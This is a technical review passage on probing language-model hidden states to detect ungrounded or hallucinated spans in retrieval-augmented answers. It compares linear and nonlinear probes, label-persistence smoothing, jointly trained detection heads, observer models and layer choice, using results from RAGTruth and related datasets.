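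The probes also beat the other detectors in the comparison. Llama's average log-probability for the words it wrote, a simple measure of confidence, had response-level F1 scores of 0.64, 0.81 and 0.72. Prompted ChatGPT had 0.63, 0.74 and 0.74. The probes detected extrinsic errors more easily than intrinsic ones. A probe with a good overall score may therefore be weaker at finding direct contradictions, which annotators found less often in these data.

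### Span results on PsiloQA

Parchiev and colleagues tested probes on the English part of PsiloQA, using hidden states from the middle layer of Qwen3-4B. They computed every measure over characters. The attention-pooling probe had an AUROC of 0.760, an F1 of 0.725 and an intersection over union of 0.596. The boosted trees had 0.759, 0.732 and 0.612 on the same measures. A version of the trees that also used the model's attention to the context did no better overall. A Qwen3-4B judge fine-tuned to write out the unsupported spans had a similar AUROC of 0.758, but a higher F1 of 0.748 and a much higher intersection over union of 0.693.

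These F1 scores are less impressive than they look. The same model without fine-tuning marked almost nothing and had an average precision of 0.513, which suggests that about half the characters in the test set belong to ungrounded spans. Flagging every character would then give an F1 of roughly 0.68. The probes rank characters about as well as the judge, but the judge places span boundaries more accurately.

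### From token scores to flagged spans

The simplest way to obtain spans is to choose a threshold, flag every token that scores above it and join neighbouring flagged tokens. Developers usually set the threshold on validation data, for example at the value with the highest F1. Software can then highlight the corresponding words using the tokens' character positions.

To score a whole answer, Furumai and colleagues take the highest token score, since they count an answer as ungrounded if any token is. On RAGTruth's question-answering part, this worked about as well as the best competing detector, even though that detector was trained directly on whole-answer labels.

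Taking the maximum token score makes long answers more likely to trigger a false alarm. If each grounded token has a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and these chances are independent, a fully grounded 50-token answer has a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a 200-token answer, the chance is 18%. Averaging the scores avoids this problem but can hide a single wrong word in a long answer. A pooling probe trained on whole answers learns a compromise between the two.

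Token scores also tend to jump up and down within a phrase, whereas annotators mark continuous stretches. CORTEX, the detector by Furumai and colleagues, corrects for this with label-persistence smoothing, which relies on neighbouring tokens usually having the same label. The method assigns a weight to every possible labelling of the answer's tokens as grounded or ungrounded. This weight is a product of factors. Each token contributes s, its probe score, if it is labelled ungrounded, and 1 − s if it is labelled grounded. Each pair of neighbours contributes the "stay probability" if their labels match, and one minus that probability if they differ. A token's smoothed score is the total weight of the labellings in which it is ungrounded, divided by the total weight of all labellings.

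Take three tokens with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 and a stay probability of 0.9. They have eight possible labellings, where 1 means ungrounded:

| Labelling | Factor from scores | Factor from neighbours | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.13122 |
| 1 1 0 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.00162 |
| 0 1 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.018 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.00162 |
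| 0 1 0 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| 1 0 1 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.00648 |
| 1 0 0 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.00648 |
| 0 0 1 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.072 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 0.00648 |
| 0 0 0 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.00648 |

The four labellings in which the middle token is ungrounded have a total weight of 0.13448, out of 0.16040 for all eight. The middle token's score therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.13448 / 0.16040, or about 0.84. At a threshold of 0.5, the smoothed scores give one three-token span, whereas the raw scores would give two one-token spans.

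Smoothing can also remove a correct flag. With scores of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the same calculation lowers the middle token from 0.9 to about 0.30. If that token is a wrong year surrounded by correct text, the error goes unflagged. In a related example from Furumai and colleagues, smoothing merged several nearby errors into one long span, including the grounded words between them.

For real answers, the method uses the forward–backward algorithm, which gets the same result with one sweep from each end of the text, without listing every possible labelling. The backward sweep needs the complete answer, so full smoothing isn't possible while a model is still writing.

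Furumai and colleagues use a stay probability of 0.993 for scoring tokens, though most high values worked about equally well. For scoring answers they use 0.93, because too much smoothing distorts the maximum. On RAGTruth, with hidden states from Qwen3-8B, smoothing raised average precision from 0.53 to 0.59 for CORTEX and from 0.42 to 0.51 for SAPLMA, the early probe design mentioned above. Smoothing therefore brought a standard probe close to unsmoothed CORTEX, whose more elaborate input compares hidden states with and without the documents. A fair comparison between probes has to apply the same smoothing to all of them.

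### Does a nonlinear probe help?

Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) make the most systematic case for linear probes in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three datasets that pair prewritten correct and hallucinated answers. They ran each answer through a model and read the hidden state at the last token. Logistic regression, the linear probe described here, had an average AUROC of 0.952 at the best layer. An MLP with 256 hidden units differed from it by at most 0.002 in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

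Lee and colleagues also built twelve more complicated alternatives. Some used changes in the hidden state from layer to layer, and others projected it onto the model's vocabulary. Eleven had AUROCs between 0.680 and 0.890, all well below logistic regression, and the twelfth applies only to transfer between datasets. But these probes were designed to test particular hypotheses, so their low scores don't rule out that another nonlinear probe could beat logistic regression. The close match between logistic regression and the MLP is stronger evidence against that.

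The "mean shift" in the title is the difference between the average hidden state of hallucinated answers and that of correct ones. Scoring answers only by their position along this direction gave an AUROC of 0.834. The full linear probe did better because it can also account for correlations between components. If two components usually rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to errors, the probe can subtract one from the other to cancel the shared variation.

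When Lee and colleagues removed the mean-shift direction from the hidden states, detection fell to chance. They present this as evidence that the signal depends on that direction. But a linear probe must fall to chance after this removal, because the training loss of logistic regression is lowest with all weights at zero when the two classes have the same average. The experiment therefore can't show whether a nonlinear signal remains.

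Regularization, a penalty on large weights, mattered more than the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe. Logistic regression's average AUROC was 0.952 with regularization and 0.928 without it, while SAPLMA's small neural network scored 0.919. Some reported advantages of complex probes may therefore come from comparing them with a poorly regularized linear probe.

The three datasets are only partly about grounding. TruthfulQA's questions come without documents, and its labels mark whether answers are true. The other two, HaluEval-Dialogue and FaithDial, pair each dialogue reply with a short source text, so their labels can reflect whether the source supports the reply. Lee and colleagues do not state whether they included these source texts in the model's input. If they didn't, the probe could not have compared the reply with its source, and its high score must have come from other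 features of the reply.

The result also may not apply to answers that a model writes itself. In a small test, Lee and colleagues used the mean-shift direction from the paired examples to score 817 of the model's own answers to TruthfulQA questions. The AUROC was 0.477, about chance. The corresponding direction for the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the original one. A linear probe trained on such answers might still work well, but Lee and colleagues did not examine that in this test.

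Two studies report gains from more complex probes. Salehmohamed and colleagues had Llama 2 7B answer questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that pairs each question with a passage and includes questions the passage can't answer. Another language model labelled the answers as grounded or not. On 5,000 test answers, an MLP that read the average of all layers and tokens had an AUROC of 0.744. An MLP that processed each layer separately had 0.807, and a small transformer that combined information first across tokens and then across layers had 0.858. The probes added at most about 7 milliseconds per answer, while writing the answer took more than 4 seconds.

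All five probes in this study are nonlinear, so the study can't show that nonlinearity helps. The weakest probe discards nearly all information about where in the answer and in which layer a signal occurs. Much of the other probes' improvement over it may come from keeping that information, which a linear probe with attention pooling also partly keeps.

Liang and Wang compared an MLP with a linear probe on single tokens, using hidden states from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers, the MLP had an AUROC of 0.953 and the linear probe 0.902. But when 10% of grounded tokens were falsely flagged, the MLP's recall was only slightly higher, at 0.702 compared with 0.689. Their results table also lists accuracies identical to the AUROCs to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures, so at least one of them is in doubt. LongFact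 supplies no documents, and its labels indicate whether names, dates and citations in the answers are correct according to a web search. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the setting, since Liang and Wang scored single tokens in freely written text.

SIRIN compares two methods on whole retrieval-augmented answers in RAGTruth, but the methods differ in both the classifier and how they combine tokens. Boosted trees on averaged hidden states had a slightly higher AUROC than the attention-pooling probe for question answering (0.879 against 0.869). The two were equal for data-to-text writing (0.853), but the trees were clearly worse for summarization (0.765 against 0.828). The way of combining tokens may matter more here than the form of the classifier.

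None of these experiments compares linear and nonlinear probes, both well regularized, on the same retrieval-augmented answers, with human span labels and the retrieved documents in the input. Until one does, a regularized linear probe is the sensible baseline, and attention pooling is the first addition to try. A more complex probe is worth using only if it beats both with the same smoothing and choice of layers.

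### Training the model together with the probe

All the probes so far leave the language model unchanged. RAGognizer, by Ridder and colleagues, attaches an MLP called a detection head to the model's middle layer and trains both together. It uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original weights fixed but adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The training loss is

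L = L_text + λ · L_detect,

where L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, L_detect is the probe's token-level loss, and both count only the tokens of the answer. Ridder and colleagues set λ to 1. The gradient of L_detect changes the detection head and also passes back through the hidden states to the corrections in the earlier layers. Training therefore moves the hidden states of grounded and ungrounded tokens further apart.

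Ridder and colleagues created RAGognize, a dataset of 18,492 answers to questions about recent events, for training and testing. About half the prompts lack the passage needed to answer, and a language model marked the unsupported spans. In Llama 2 7B, joint training raised the middle-layer AUROC for separating supported from unsupported tokens from 0.789 to 0.896. Fine-tuning the model on reference answers without the detection loss did not produce a similar improvement.

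Joint training also cut the model's share of ungrounded answers from 57.0% to 13.3%. Part of this drop came from refusals, which rose from 23% to 45% of prompts, close to the ideal of 50% for this dataset. But errors also fell when the passage was present, from 43.0% to 15.5%. The newer Qwen3-4B made few errors to begin with, and its error rate fell only from 5.6% to 3.6%.

These results can't show what the original model's hidden states contained. A linear probe on a frozen model can succeed only if the hidden states already contain the information, whereas in RAGognizer the layers below the detection head can learn to compute it. When Ridder and colleagues dropped L_text and moved the head to the last layer, AUROC rose slightly, from 0.927 to 0.937. The entire network then serves as a classifier, much like the fine-tuned text models used as alternatives to probes. RAGognizer is therefore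 evidence that a model can learn to make its errors detectable, and its scores should not be treated as those of a frozen probe.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Real-time detection of hallucinated entities in long-form generation*. According to Ridder and colleagues, Obeso's team trains a linear probe on single tokens and also tests versions that train LoRA corrections along with it. The version in RAGognizer's comparison includes a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities depart from the original ones. The aim is to improve detection with little change to what the model writes.

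RAGognizer had a token-level AUROC of 0.903 on RAGTruth's question-answering part, compared with 0.701 for the detector by Obeso and colleagues. Neither detector had trained on that data. For whole answers, Obeso and colleagues' detector scored higher on two of four datasets. Ridder and colleagues point out that training for Obeso and colleagues' detector uses the model's own knowledge as the main reference, so its weaker result on RAGTruth partly reflects a different training target.

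The penalty limits changes to the output, but it doesn't keep the hidden states fixed. Many different hidden states can produce nearly the same next-token probabilities, so training can still change them to suit the probe.

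## Reading the answer with a model that did not write it

A probe can read the hidden states of a model that did not write the answer, as in some of the experiments above. Furumai and colleagues, for example, ran answers from many models through Llama, Qwen and Mistral models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In this setup, the model that wrote the answer is the generator, and the model whose hidden states the probe reads is the observer.

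Using a second model makes it possible to probe answers from closed models such as GPT-4, whose hidden states outsiders can't obtain. It also bears on the conclusion by CH-Wang and colleagues that language models know when they are hallucinating. If another model's hidden states reveal the errors equally well, the probe need not rely on information found only in the model that wrote the answer.

### One pass through a frozen model

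The detector that Rathmayr and colleagues built works in four steps:

1. Software joins the retrieved passages, the question, the marker "Response:" and the finished answer into one text.
2. The observer, whose weights stay fixed, processes this text in a single pass and generates nothing.
3. Software takes the hidden states from one middle layer, keeps those at the answer's tokens and averages them into one vector.
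4. A linear probe converts the vector into the probability that the answer contains an unsupported span.

Between the last two steps, they rescale the vector's components and reduce it to 512 dimensions, which keeps the probe from overfitting its training set. After training, these steps combine into one weighted sum, which takes less than half a millisecond. The observer's pass takes 60 to 198 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, depending on the observer's size.

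The probe doesn't use the hidden states at the passage tokens. These tokens come before the answer, so their states are identical for every answer to the same prompt and can't show which answers are grounded.

The observer has no access to the generator's next-token probabilities. In the ultrasound example, the generator may have been undecided between "good" and "best", while an observer might have given "good" a high probability. However, the generator's hidden states are themselves a fixed function of the text, which is why forced decoding can recover them. The annotators also judged only the text. If x is the documents, question and answer, **h** the generator's hidden states and y the label, then

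P(y | x, **h**) = P(y | x).

The generator's hidden states therefore contain no information about the label beyond what is in the text. They could still make that information easier for a linear probe to extract. It is an open question whether missing support is easier to detect from the generator's hidden states than from another model's.

### Results on RAGTruth

Rathmayr and colleagues trained one probe for each of four observers on RAGTruth's training answers. On the test answers, AUROC was 0.879 with Qwen2.5 3B, 0.884 with Qwen2.5 7B, 0.888 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.894 with Qwen2.5 14B. The smallest observer did almost as well as the largest, which has more than four times as many parameters. The choice of observer also made little difference to Furumai and colleagues' token-level detector, whose AUROC on RAGTruth's question-answering part was between 0.924 and 0.937 with all three of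 their models.

The larger version of the text classifier LettuceDetect had an AUROC of 0.864, lower than the probes. At a threshold of 0.5, however, its F1 of 0.792 was higher than the best probe's 0.763. A weighted average of the classifier and probe scores had an AUROC of 0.924 and an F1 of 0.820, so the two methods make partly different mistakes. Some of the gain in F1 came from choosing the weights on the test answers, since equal weights gave 0.804.

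These figures pool answers by six generators, which makes detection look easier than it is. The generators' error rates differ so widely that scoring each answer only by the error rate of the model that wrote it would give an AUROC of about 0.72. To avoid this problem, the table shows the Qwen2.5 14B observer's results for each generator separately.

| AUROC by generator | Observer probe | LettuceDetect |
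|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.811 | 0.767 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.824 | 0.731 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | 0.916 | 0.885 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | 0.842 | 0.820 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.886 | 0.882 |
| Average of the six | 0.857 | 0.826 |
| All answers pooled | 0.894 | 0.864 |

The average of 0.857 better reflects how well the probe separates a single model's grounded answers from its ungrounded ones. The probe did worst on the two closed models, for which an observer is the only option. With so few errors among their answers, its F1 at the default threshold was about 0.40. The GPT-4 figure is uncertain because it rests on 42 ungrounded answers.

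### Answers by an unfamiliar generator

All six generators also contributed to the training set, so the table can't show how well the probe would work on answers by a new model. To test this, Rathmayr and colleagues left out one generator at a time, retrained the probe and tested it on the missing generator's answers. They compared it with a probe trained on the same number of answers, including some by that generator. Leaving the generator out did not lower average AUROC, which rose by 0.002 to 0.004 depending on the observer.

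This test was lenient because all six models answered every RAGTruth prompt, so the retrained probe had already seen the other five models' answers to each test prompt. In a stricter version, Rathmayr and colleagues also removed the test prompts from the training data. Average AUROC then fell by 0.003, with an interval for the change of −0.018 to +0.013 that reflects variation between generators. A third experiment kept the generator in the training set and changed only the set's composition, which changed AUROC by 0.001. They conclude that an unfamiliar generator lowers AUROC by at most about 0.02.

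That limit applies to generators like those in RAGTruth, which all date from 2023. When Llama 2 13B was left out of the training data, Llama 2 7B and 70B were still in it, and when GPT-4 was left out, GPT-3.5 was still in it. A current model that makes fewer and subtler errors could cause a larger drop.

Rathmayr and colleagues expect that a probe trained on one observer's hidden states would fail on another's, though they did not test this. Replacing the observer means recomputing the hidden states and retraining the probe, which takes less than an hour.

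### Asking the observer outright

An observer can also judge the answer directly. Rathmayr and colleagues showed each observer the same passages, question and answer, asked whether the context failed to support any part of the answer, and used the probability of "Yes" as a score. AUROC rose with model size from 0.661 to 0.728 for the Qwen models, but was 0.418 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is worse than chance. In every case, the AUROC of the probe on the same model was at least 0.166 higher.

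Rathmayr and colleagues infer that the hidden states contain information that is missing from the verdict. However, they used a single prompt and did not tune it for any of the models, so they treat the verdicts' scores as lower bounds on what prompting could achieve. The result for Llama may be due more to the prompt than to the model.

The probe was also trained on 15,090 labelled answers, while the prompted models were given no examples. RAGTruth's labels follow conventions that can't be inferred from the prompt alone, such as the rule about empty Yelp fields. On the business descriptions, where that rule applies, the 3B model's verdicts had an AUROC of only 0.421.

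The verdict is also a kind of linear readout, because a transformer computes its preference for "Yes" over "No" as a weighted sum of its last hidden state, after rescaling, with weights learned in its original training. The experiment thus compares weights fitted to RAGTruth's labels with weights that were not. When Parchiev and colleagues fine-tuned a judge in the PsiloQA experiment described earlier, its AUROC was practically the same as the attention-pooling probe's. Much of the gap that Rathmayr and colleagues found may therefore come from this difference in training.

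### Earlier evidence from other observers

In 2023, CH-Wang and colleagues ran responses generated by Llama 2 13B through Llama 2 7B and 70B and trained new probes on the hidden states. They found no statistically significant difference in detection between the three models, which weakens the case that the probes depended on information available only in the model that generated the responses.

The evidence is limited because CH-Wang and colleagues give no scores for this experiment. Their dialogue test set has only about 185 replies, so they could easily have missed a small advantage. The three models also belong to one family and probably share many strengths and gaps, so detecting a 13B model's errors with a 7B model from the same family is weaker evidence than detecting them with an unrelated model would be.

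In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) used unrelated observer models to read text written by OpenAI models. The observers were mainly Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Each example consisted of a source followed by a continuation, and a linear probe read the observer's hidden state at the final full stop, by which point the observer had processed the whole sentence. F1 was 0.99 on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles and 0.97 on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

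The probe did worse on ContraTales, a set of 2,000 short stories that O'Neill and colleagues created. Some of the stories end in a contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The probe's F1 was 0.75, rising to 0.84 with the largest observer. If half the stories contain a contradiction, flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67. The near-perfect results on news therefore don't show that the observers can detect contradictions in general.

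The errors in these datasets are synthetic. For the news summaries, a version of GPT-4.1 replaced one sentence, as instructed, either keeping to the article or inventing a detail. Because the inventions were requested, GPT-4.1 had made no mistake that its hidden states could have reflected, so the probe must have used something in the text. But details invented on request may be easier to recognize than a model's own errors, and O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made their scores too high. A probe trained on one news dataset lost little accuracy on the other, but the same model had written the errors in both.

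The probe may also have responded partly to repetition. When O'Neill and colleagues applied it to a million passages of unrelated text, the lowest scores went to passages that repeated phrases. They also changed Gemma 2 2B's hidden states along the probe's direction as the model began to write summaries. Strongly adding the "hallucinated" direction produced a hallucination rate of 86%. Subtracting it brought the rate to 35%, but the repetition rate rose to 84%. Copying is one way to stay grounded, so a direction that separates new wording from repeated wording would score well on many datasets. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because word overlap with the source, measured directly, did much worse than the probe on news.

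### Whether the writer has an advantage

Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a probe on any generator's own hidden states, so they can't say how much accuracy their method loses by comparison. Other work on RAGTruth allows a rough comparison. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGLens, which separates hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at any token. A small classifier uses the most informative features. Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens and older detectors, including SAPLMA, on answers by two Llama 2 models, using each model's own hidden states.

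| AUROC on RAGTruth | Hidden states from | Answers by Llama 2 7B | Answers by Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | The writer | 0.711 | 0.803 |
| RAGLens | The writer | 0.841 | 0.896 |
| Rathmayr and colleagues' probe | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.842 | 0.916 |

The observer, Qwen2.5 14B, does at least as well as the best detector that reads the writer's internals. But the observer is newer and larger than both writers, its probe was trained on answers by all six generators, and the classifiers differ. Any of these differences could hide an advantage to reading the writer's internals.

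Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) make a more direct comparison in *LUMINA*, using a score that needs no training. The score combines two measurements. One is how much a model's next-token probabilities change when random documents replace the retrieved ones. The other is how late in its layers the model settles on the next token, which they interpret as a sign that it is using knowledge from its weights. They scored the same answers with several models, and the model that wrote an answer was not always the best at scoring it. On answers by Llama 3 8B, for example, Llama 2 7B did as well as Llama 3 8B or better. They designed the score to measure how much the model writing an answer relied on the retrieved documents. A different model can't observe that directly, so its success suggests that the score partly reflects the text itself.

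A model's hidden states can contain information about its own correctness that another model's lack, even when both predict it equally well on average. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found this for factual questions without documents in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a given model would answer a question correctly, using hidden states for the question alone. Over whole test sets, another model's hidden states usually worked about as well as the model's own. But the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, so signs that one would succeed were also good evidence about the other. On questions where only one model was right, the model's own hidden states did about 5% better in all nine factual comparisons. They had no such advantage in mathematics.

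Grounding may differ, because a grounding probe reads the finished answer and doesn't have to predict it. Still, the method of Ashuach and colleagues would suit a matched comparison of probes trained on the writer's and an observer's hidden states for the same answers. None of these studies makes that comparison, but RAGTruth already has the necessary data, since four models with public weights answered every prompt.

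Researchers could run the answers by Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B through both models and train a separate probe for each of the four combinations, with the same pooling, capacity control and number of training answers. If one model's hidden states are more informative in general, its probes will do better on both sets of answers. If there is a private signal, each model's probes will do relatively better on that model's own answers. The test would be most sensitive on prompts where only one model wrote an ungrounded answer.

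If probes on the writer and the observer did equally well even on those prompts, they would be using information that any competent model encodes when it reads the answer. A high score would then not be evidence that the writer had detected its own error, and users of closed models could rely on an observer without losing accuracy. Both probes could still be picking up something other than missing support, such as the answer's length or wording, which both models also encode.

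If a probe works better on the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer than on another model's, the writer's states must make something accessible that the other model's do not. This is most likely the writer's uncertainty between possible words and its recall of facts from training. A probe that depended on these would miss errors the writer made with confidence.

The observer could also do better than the generator because it may correctly read a passage that the generator misread. Running the generator again in forced decoding would reproduce the same hidden states, including the misreading. If so, developers would benefit from an observer that makes different mistakes from the generator. The small gain between the 3B and 14B observers suggests that a larger model alone would not add much.

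## Which layers and token positions carry the signal

A probe uses only a small part of what the model computes, whether it reads the writer or an observer. Qwen2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a 200-token answer gives 9,600 hidden states to choose from. AUROC fell by 0.054 to 0.078 when Rathmayr and colleagues read the final layer instead of a middle one, and by 0.100 to 0.123 when they read one token near the end of the answer instead of averaging over all its tokens. AUROC differed by only 0.015 between their smallest and largest observers, so the choice of layer and position mattered much more than the choice of model.

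### How a layer sweep works

A layer sweep compares layers by training one probe on each:

1. Run every labelled answer through the model once and save the hidden states at each layer.
2. Train a separate probe for each layer, with the same labels, pooling and regularization.
3. Score all the probes on validation data and choose the layer with the highest score.
4. Measure the chosen probe on test data that played no part in the choice.

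The separate test data are necessary because the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates that layer's true performance. Suppose that 32 layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80 and that each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors were independent, the best measured score would be about 0.82. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so their errors are correlated and the bias is smaller. Lee and colleagues checked their procedure with a stricter form of cross-validation and found a bias of at most 0.010.

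Hidden states usually grow in size with depth, so a fixed penalty on large weights constrains a probe on an early layer more than one on a late layer. This can distort comparisons between layers unless the components are first rescaled. Shared prompts can also distort these comparisons. In RAGTruth, each prompt has six answers, and all six should be on the same side of every split. Otherwise, a probe can score higher by using features of prompts that were in its training data.

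### Where probes work best

Grounding probes can be compared with probes for a different target, correctness, using two studies. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA and on HaluBench, a set of questions from several domains with answers that an automated judge marked as pass or fail. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) predicted whether Qwen3 models would answer trivia, arithmetic and medical questions correctly without documents. In the table, depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers, so 50% is the middle of the model.

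| Study | Model | Task | Target | Depth of the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | Dialogue, restaurant descriptions | Ungrounded answer | 25–50% |
| CH-Wang and colleagues | Llama 2 13B | News summaries | Ungrounded answer | High at 25–50%, highest near 100% |
| Rathmayr and colleagues | Four observers | RAGTruth | Ungrounded answer | 50–58% (upper half only) |
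| Xiong and colleagues | Four models, 0.6 to 8 billion parameters | RAGTruth summaries and question answering | Ungrounded answer | Around the middle |
| Xiong and colleagues | The same four | RAGTruth data-to-text | Ungrounded answer | No clear peak |
| Ridder and Schilling | Llama 2 7B | Questions on recent events | Ungrounded sentence | Middle ahead of last (only these two tested) |
| Ridder and Schilling | Mistral 7B | Questions on recent events | Ungrounded sentence | Last ahead of middle (only these two tested) |
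| Lee and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B | Prewritten answers and dialogue replies | Hallucinated answer | 38–50% |
| Lee and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Prewritten answers and dialogue replies | Hallucinated answer | 64% |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama 3.3 70B | TruthfulQA | False answer | 80% |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | Llama 3.3 70B | HaluBench | Failed answer | 85% (deepest tested) |
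| Mrykhin and Malykh | Qwen3, three sizes | Questions without documents | Wrong answer | 68–89% |

Most of the grounding probes worked best near the middle of the model, but the peaks were broad. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, CH-Wang and colleagues found that scores rose gradually until somewhere between layers 10 and 20, then declined. The probes reached 95% of their peak F1 as early as layer 4. In a set of news summaries with deliberately edited errors, invented details were easier to detect than contradictions at every layer. Both were generally easiest to detect between layers 10 and 20, so contradictions don't seem to require probing a different layer.

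News summaries written by the model were an exception to the decline. Scores rose again from layer 30 and peaked at layer 40, the last layer. That layer's hidden state determines the model's next-token probabilities, so it directly reflects the model's uncertainty about the next word. The model's average log-probability was also a fairly good detector on these summaries. The late rise may therefore come from uncertainty, although no experiment has tested this.

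Rathmayr and colleagues chose their layers by cross-validation on 5,000 training answers, testing only seven layers per observer, all in the upper half of the stack. Counted from the end, the best layer was 15 of 36 in Qwen2.5 3B, 12 of 28 in the 7B model, 20 of 48 in the 14B model, and 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The Llama layer was the lowest they tried, so the best layer in that model could be lower.

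Xiong and colleagues tested their detector, RAGLens, across the full depth of four models. RAGLens uses features extracted from the hidden states, so its performance by layer may differ somewhat from a linear probe's. The pattern across layers was similar for all four models but varied among the three RAGTruth tasks. Detection peaked around the middle layers for summaries and question answering, but the choice of layer made little difference for data-to-text writing. Pooling the three tasks would hide this difference.

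In Ridder and Schilling's experiments, which layer was more accurate depended on how they divided the data. They balanced the classes, so chance accuracy was 50%, and trained ten MLPs for each setting on the last token of each sentence. With Llama 2 7B, average accuracy was 65.4% for the middle layer and 60.4% for the last. But when they trained and tested separate probes for prompts with and without the relevant passage, the last layer was more accurate in both groups, at 77.6% versus 75.2% and 87.1% versus 82.9%. Without the passage, the main task is to recognize whether the model declined to answer. The middle layer may therefore have done better on the combined data because its probes handled two different problems at once better, not because it carries a clearer signal for either.

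The studies of correctness found deeper peaks, between 68% and 89% depth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu chose in advance to read layers between 60% and 85% depth because earlier research had located truth-related directions in the upper third of the network. In their single-layer results on HaluBench, AUROC rose steadily from 0.741 at 20% depth to 0.898 at 85%. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 0.611 at 20% to 0.718 at 80%, then dipped to 0.711 at 85%. Their sweep did not cover the last layers or the RAGTruth dataset, on which their probes scored near chance.

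On TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues found the best layer at 44% depth in Llama 3.1 8B, 50% in Mistral 7B and 64% in Qwen2.5 7B, all well below the 80% in Llama 3.3 70B. These results are evidence against a simple rule that models compare an answer with its documents in the middle layers and judge truth later. The studies also differ in model size, numeric precision and the tokens they use, so the target is only one possible reason for the deeper peaks. Mrykhin and Malykh suggest counting from the end of the network instead, since the median best layer was between 7 and 11 layers from the end in all three Qwen3 models. By that count, the best layers for the four observers were 12 to 20 from the end.

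For a new model, the middle layer is a reasonable first choice. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, it had an average AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.952 for the best layer chosen with hindsight. Anyone with enough labelled answers to train a probe can also test every layer, because one pass through the model produces all the hidden states.

### Attention and feed-forward outputs

CH-Wang and colleagues found that single-layer probes did slightly better on feed-forward outputs than on attention outputs, and performed best at slightly deeper layers. An ensemble of feed-forward probes also beat an ensemble of attention probes by a small but statistically significant margin. These results may be surprising, since information from the passage can reach the answer only through attention.

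This doesn't show that the feed-forward step does the comparison with the passage. Its input already includes what the attention step earlier in the same layer brought in, and it may only put that information into a form that a linear probe can use more easily.

Ridder and Schilling probed the intermediate values that the feed-forward step computes before producing its output. These probes did about as well as probes on ordinary hidden states. In the middle layer of Llama 2 7B, accuracy was 66.0% for the intermediate values and 65.4% for the hidden state. In the last layer of Mistral 7B, it was 74.9% for the intermediate values and 73.3% for the hidden state. Since ordinary hidden states are easier to extract, these results give little reason to use the intermediate values instead.

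### Which tokens to read

A whole-answer probe also needs a rule for reducing hundreds of token vectors to one. Rathmayr and colleagues compared averaging over the answer with using either its second-last token or the last token of the prompt, the two positions used by an earlier method, semantic entropy probes. The table gives cross-validated AUROC, with each position read at its own best layer unless stated otherwise. These scores are comparable only with each other, because the final probes had more training data.

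| Hidden states used | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the answer | 0.733 | 0.778 | 0.803 | 0.785 |
| Average over the answer, final layer | 0.668 | 0.700 | 0.736 | 0.732 |
| Second-last answer token | 0.632 | 0.655 | 0.703 | 0.685 |
| Last prompt token | 0.524 | 0.523 | 0.522 | 0.523 |

Averaging scored higher at all 28 combinations of layer and observer, by at least 0.070. Even at the final layer, it scored higher than the second-last token did at that token's best layer.

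The second-last token comes after almost the whole answer, so its hidden state could in principle summarize every error. But the model is trained to predict the next word, which seldom requires a record of an unsupported claim several sentences earlier. Averaging the hidden states across the answer doesn't depend on such a record, because the average includes the vectors at the error itself.

For a linear probe, averaging the vectors is the same as averaging the token scores before the logistic function:

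**w**·**h̄** + b = (1/T) Σₜ (**w**·**h**ₜ + b),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and **h̄** is their average hidden state. Suppose grounded tokens score −2 and ungrounded ones +6. A fully grounded answer of 200 tokens then averages −2, and one with an eight-token error averages −1.68. The difference is small, though it may still be detectable because averaging also reduces random variation between tokens.

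Averaging over the whole answer works even though the marked spans in RAGTruth are few and short, which suggests that the signal extends beyond the marked words. The tokens after an error may carry evidence of it. Answers that contain errors may also differ throughout in style or content, and an average can pick up these differences even if they are unrelated to grounding.

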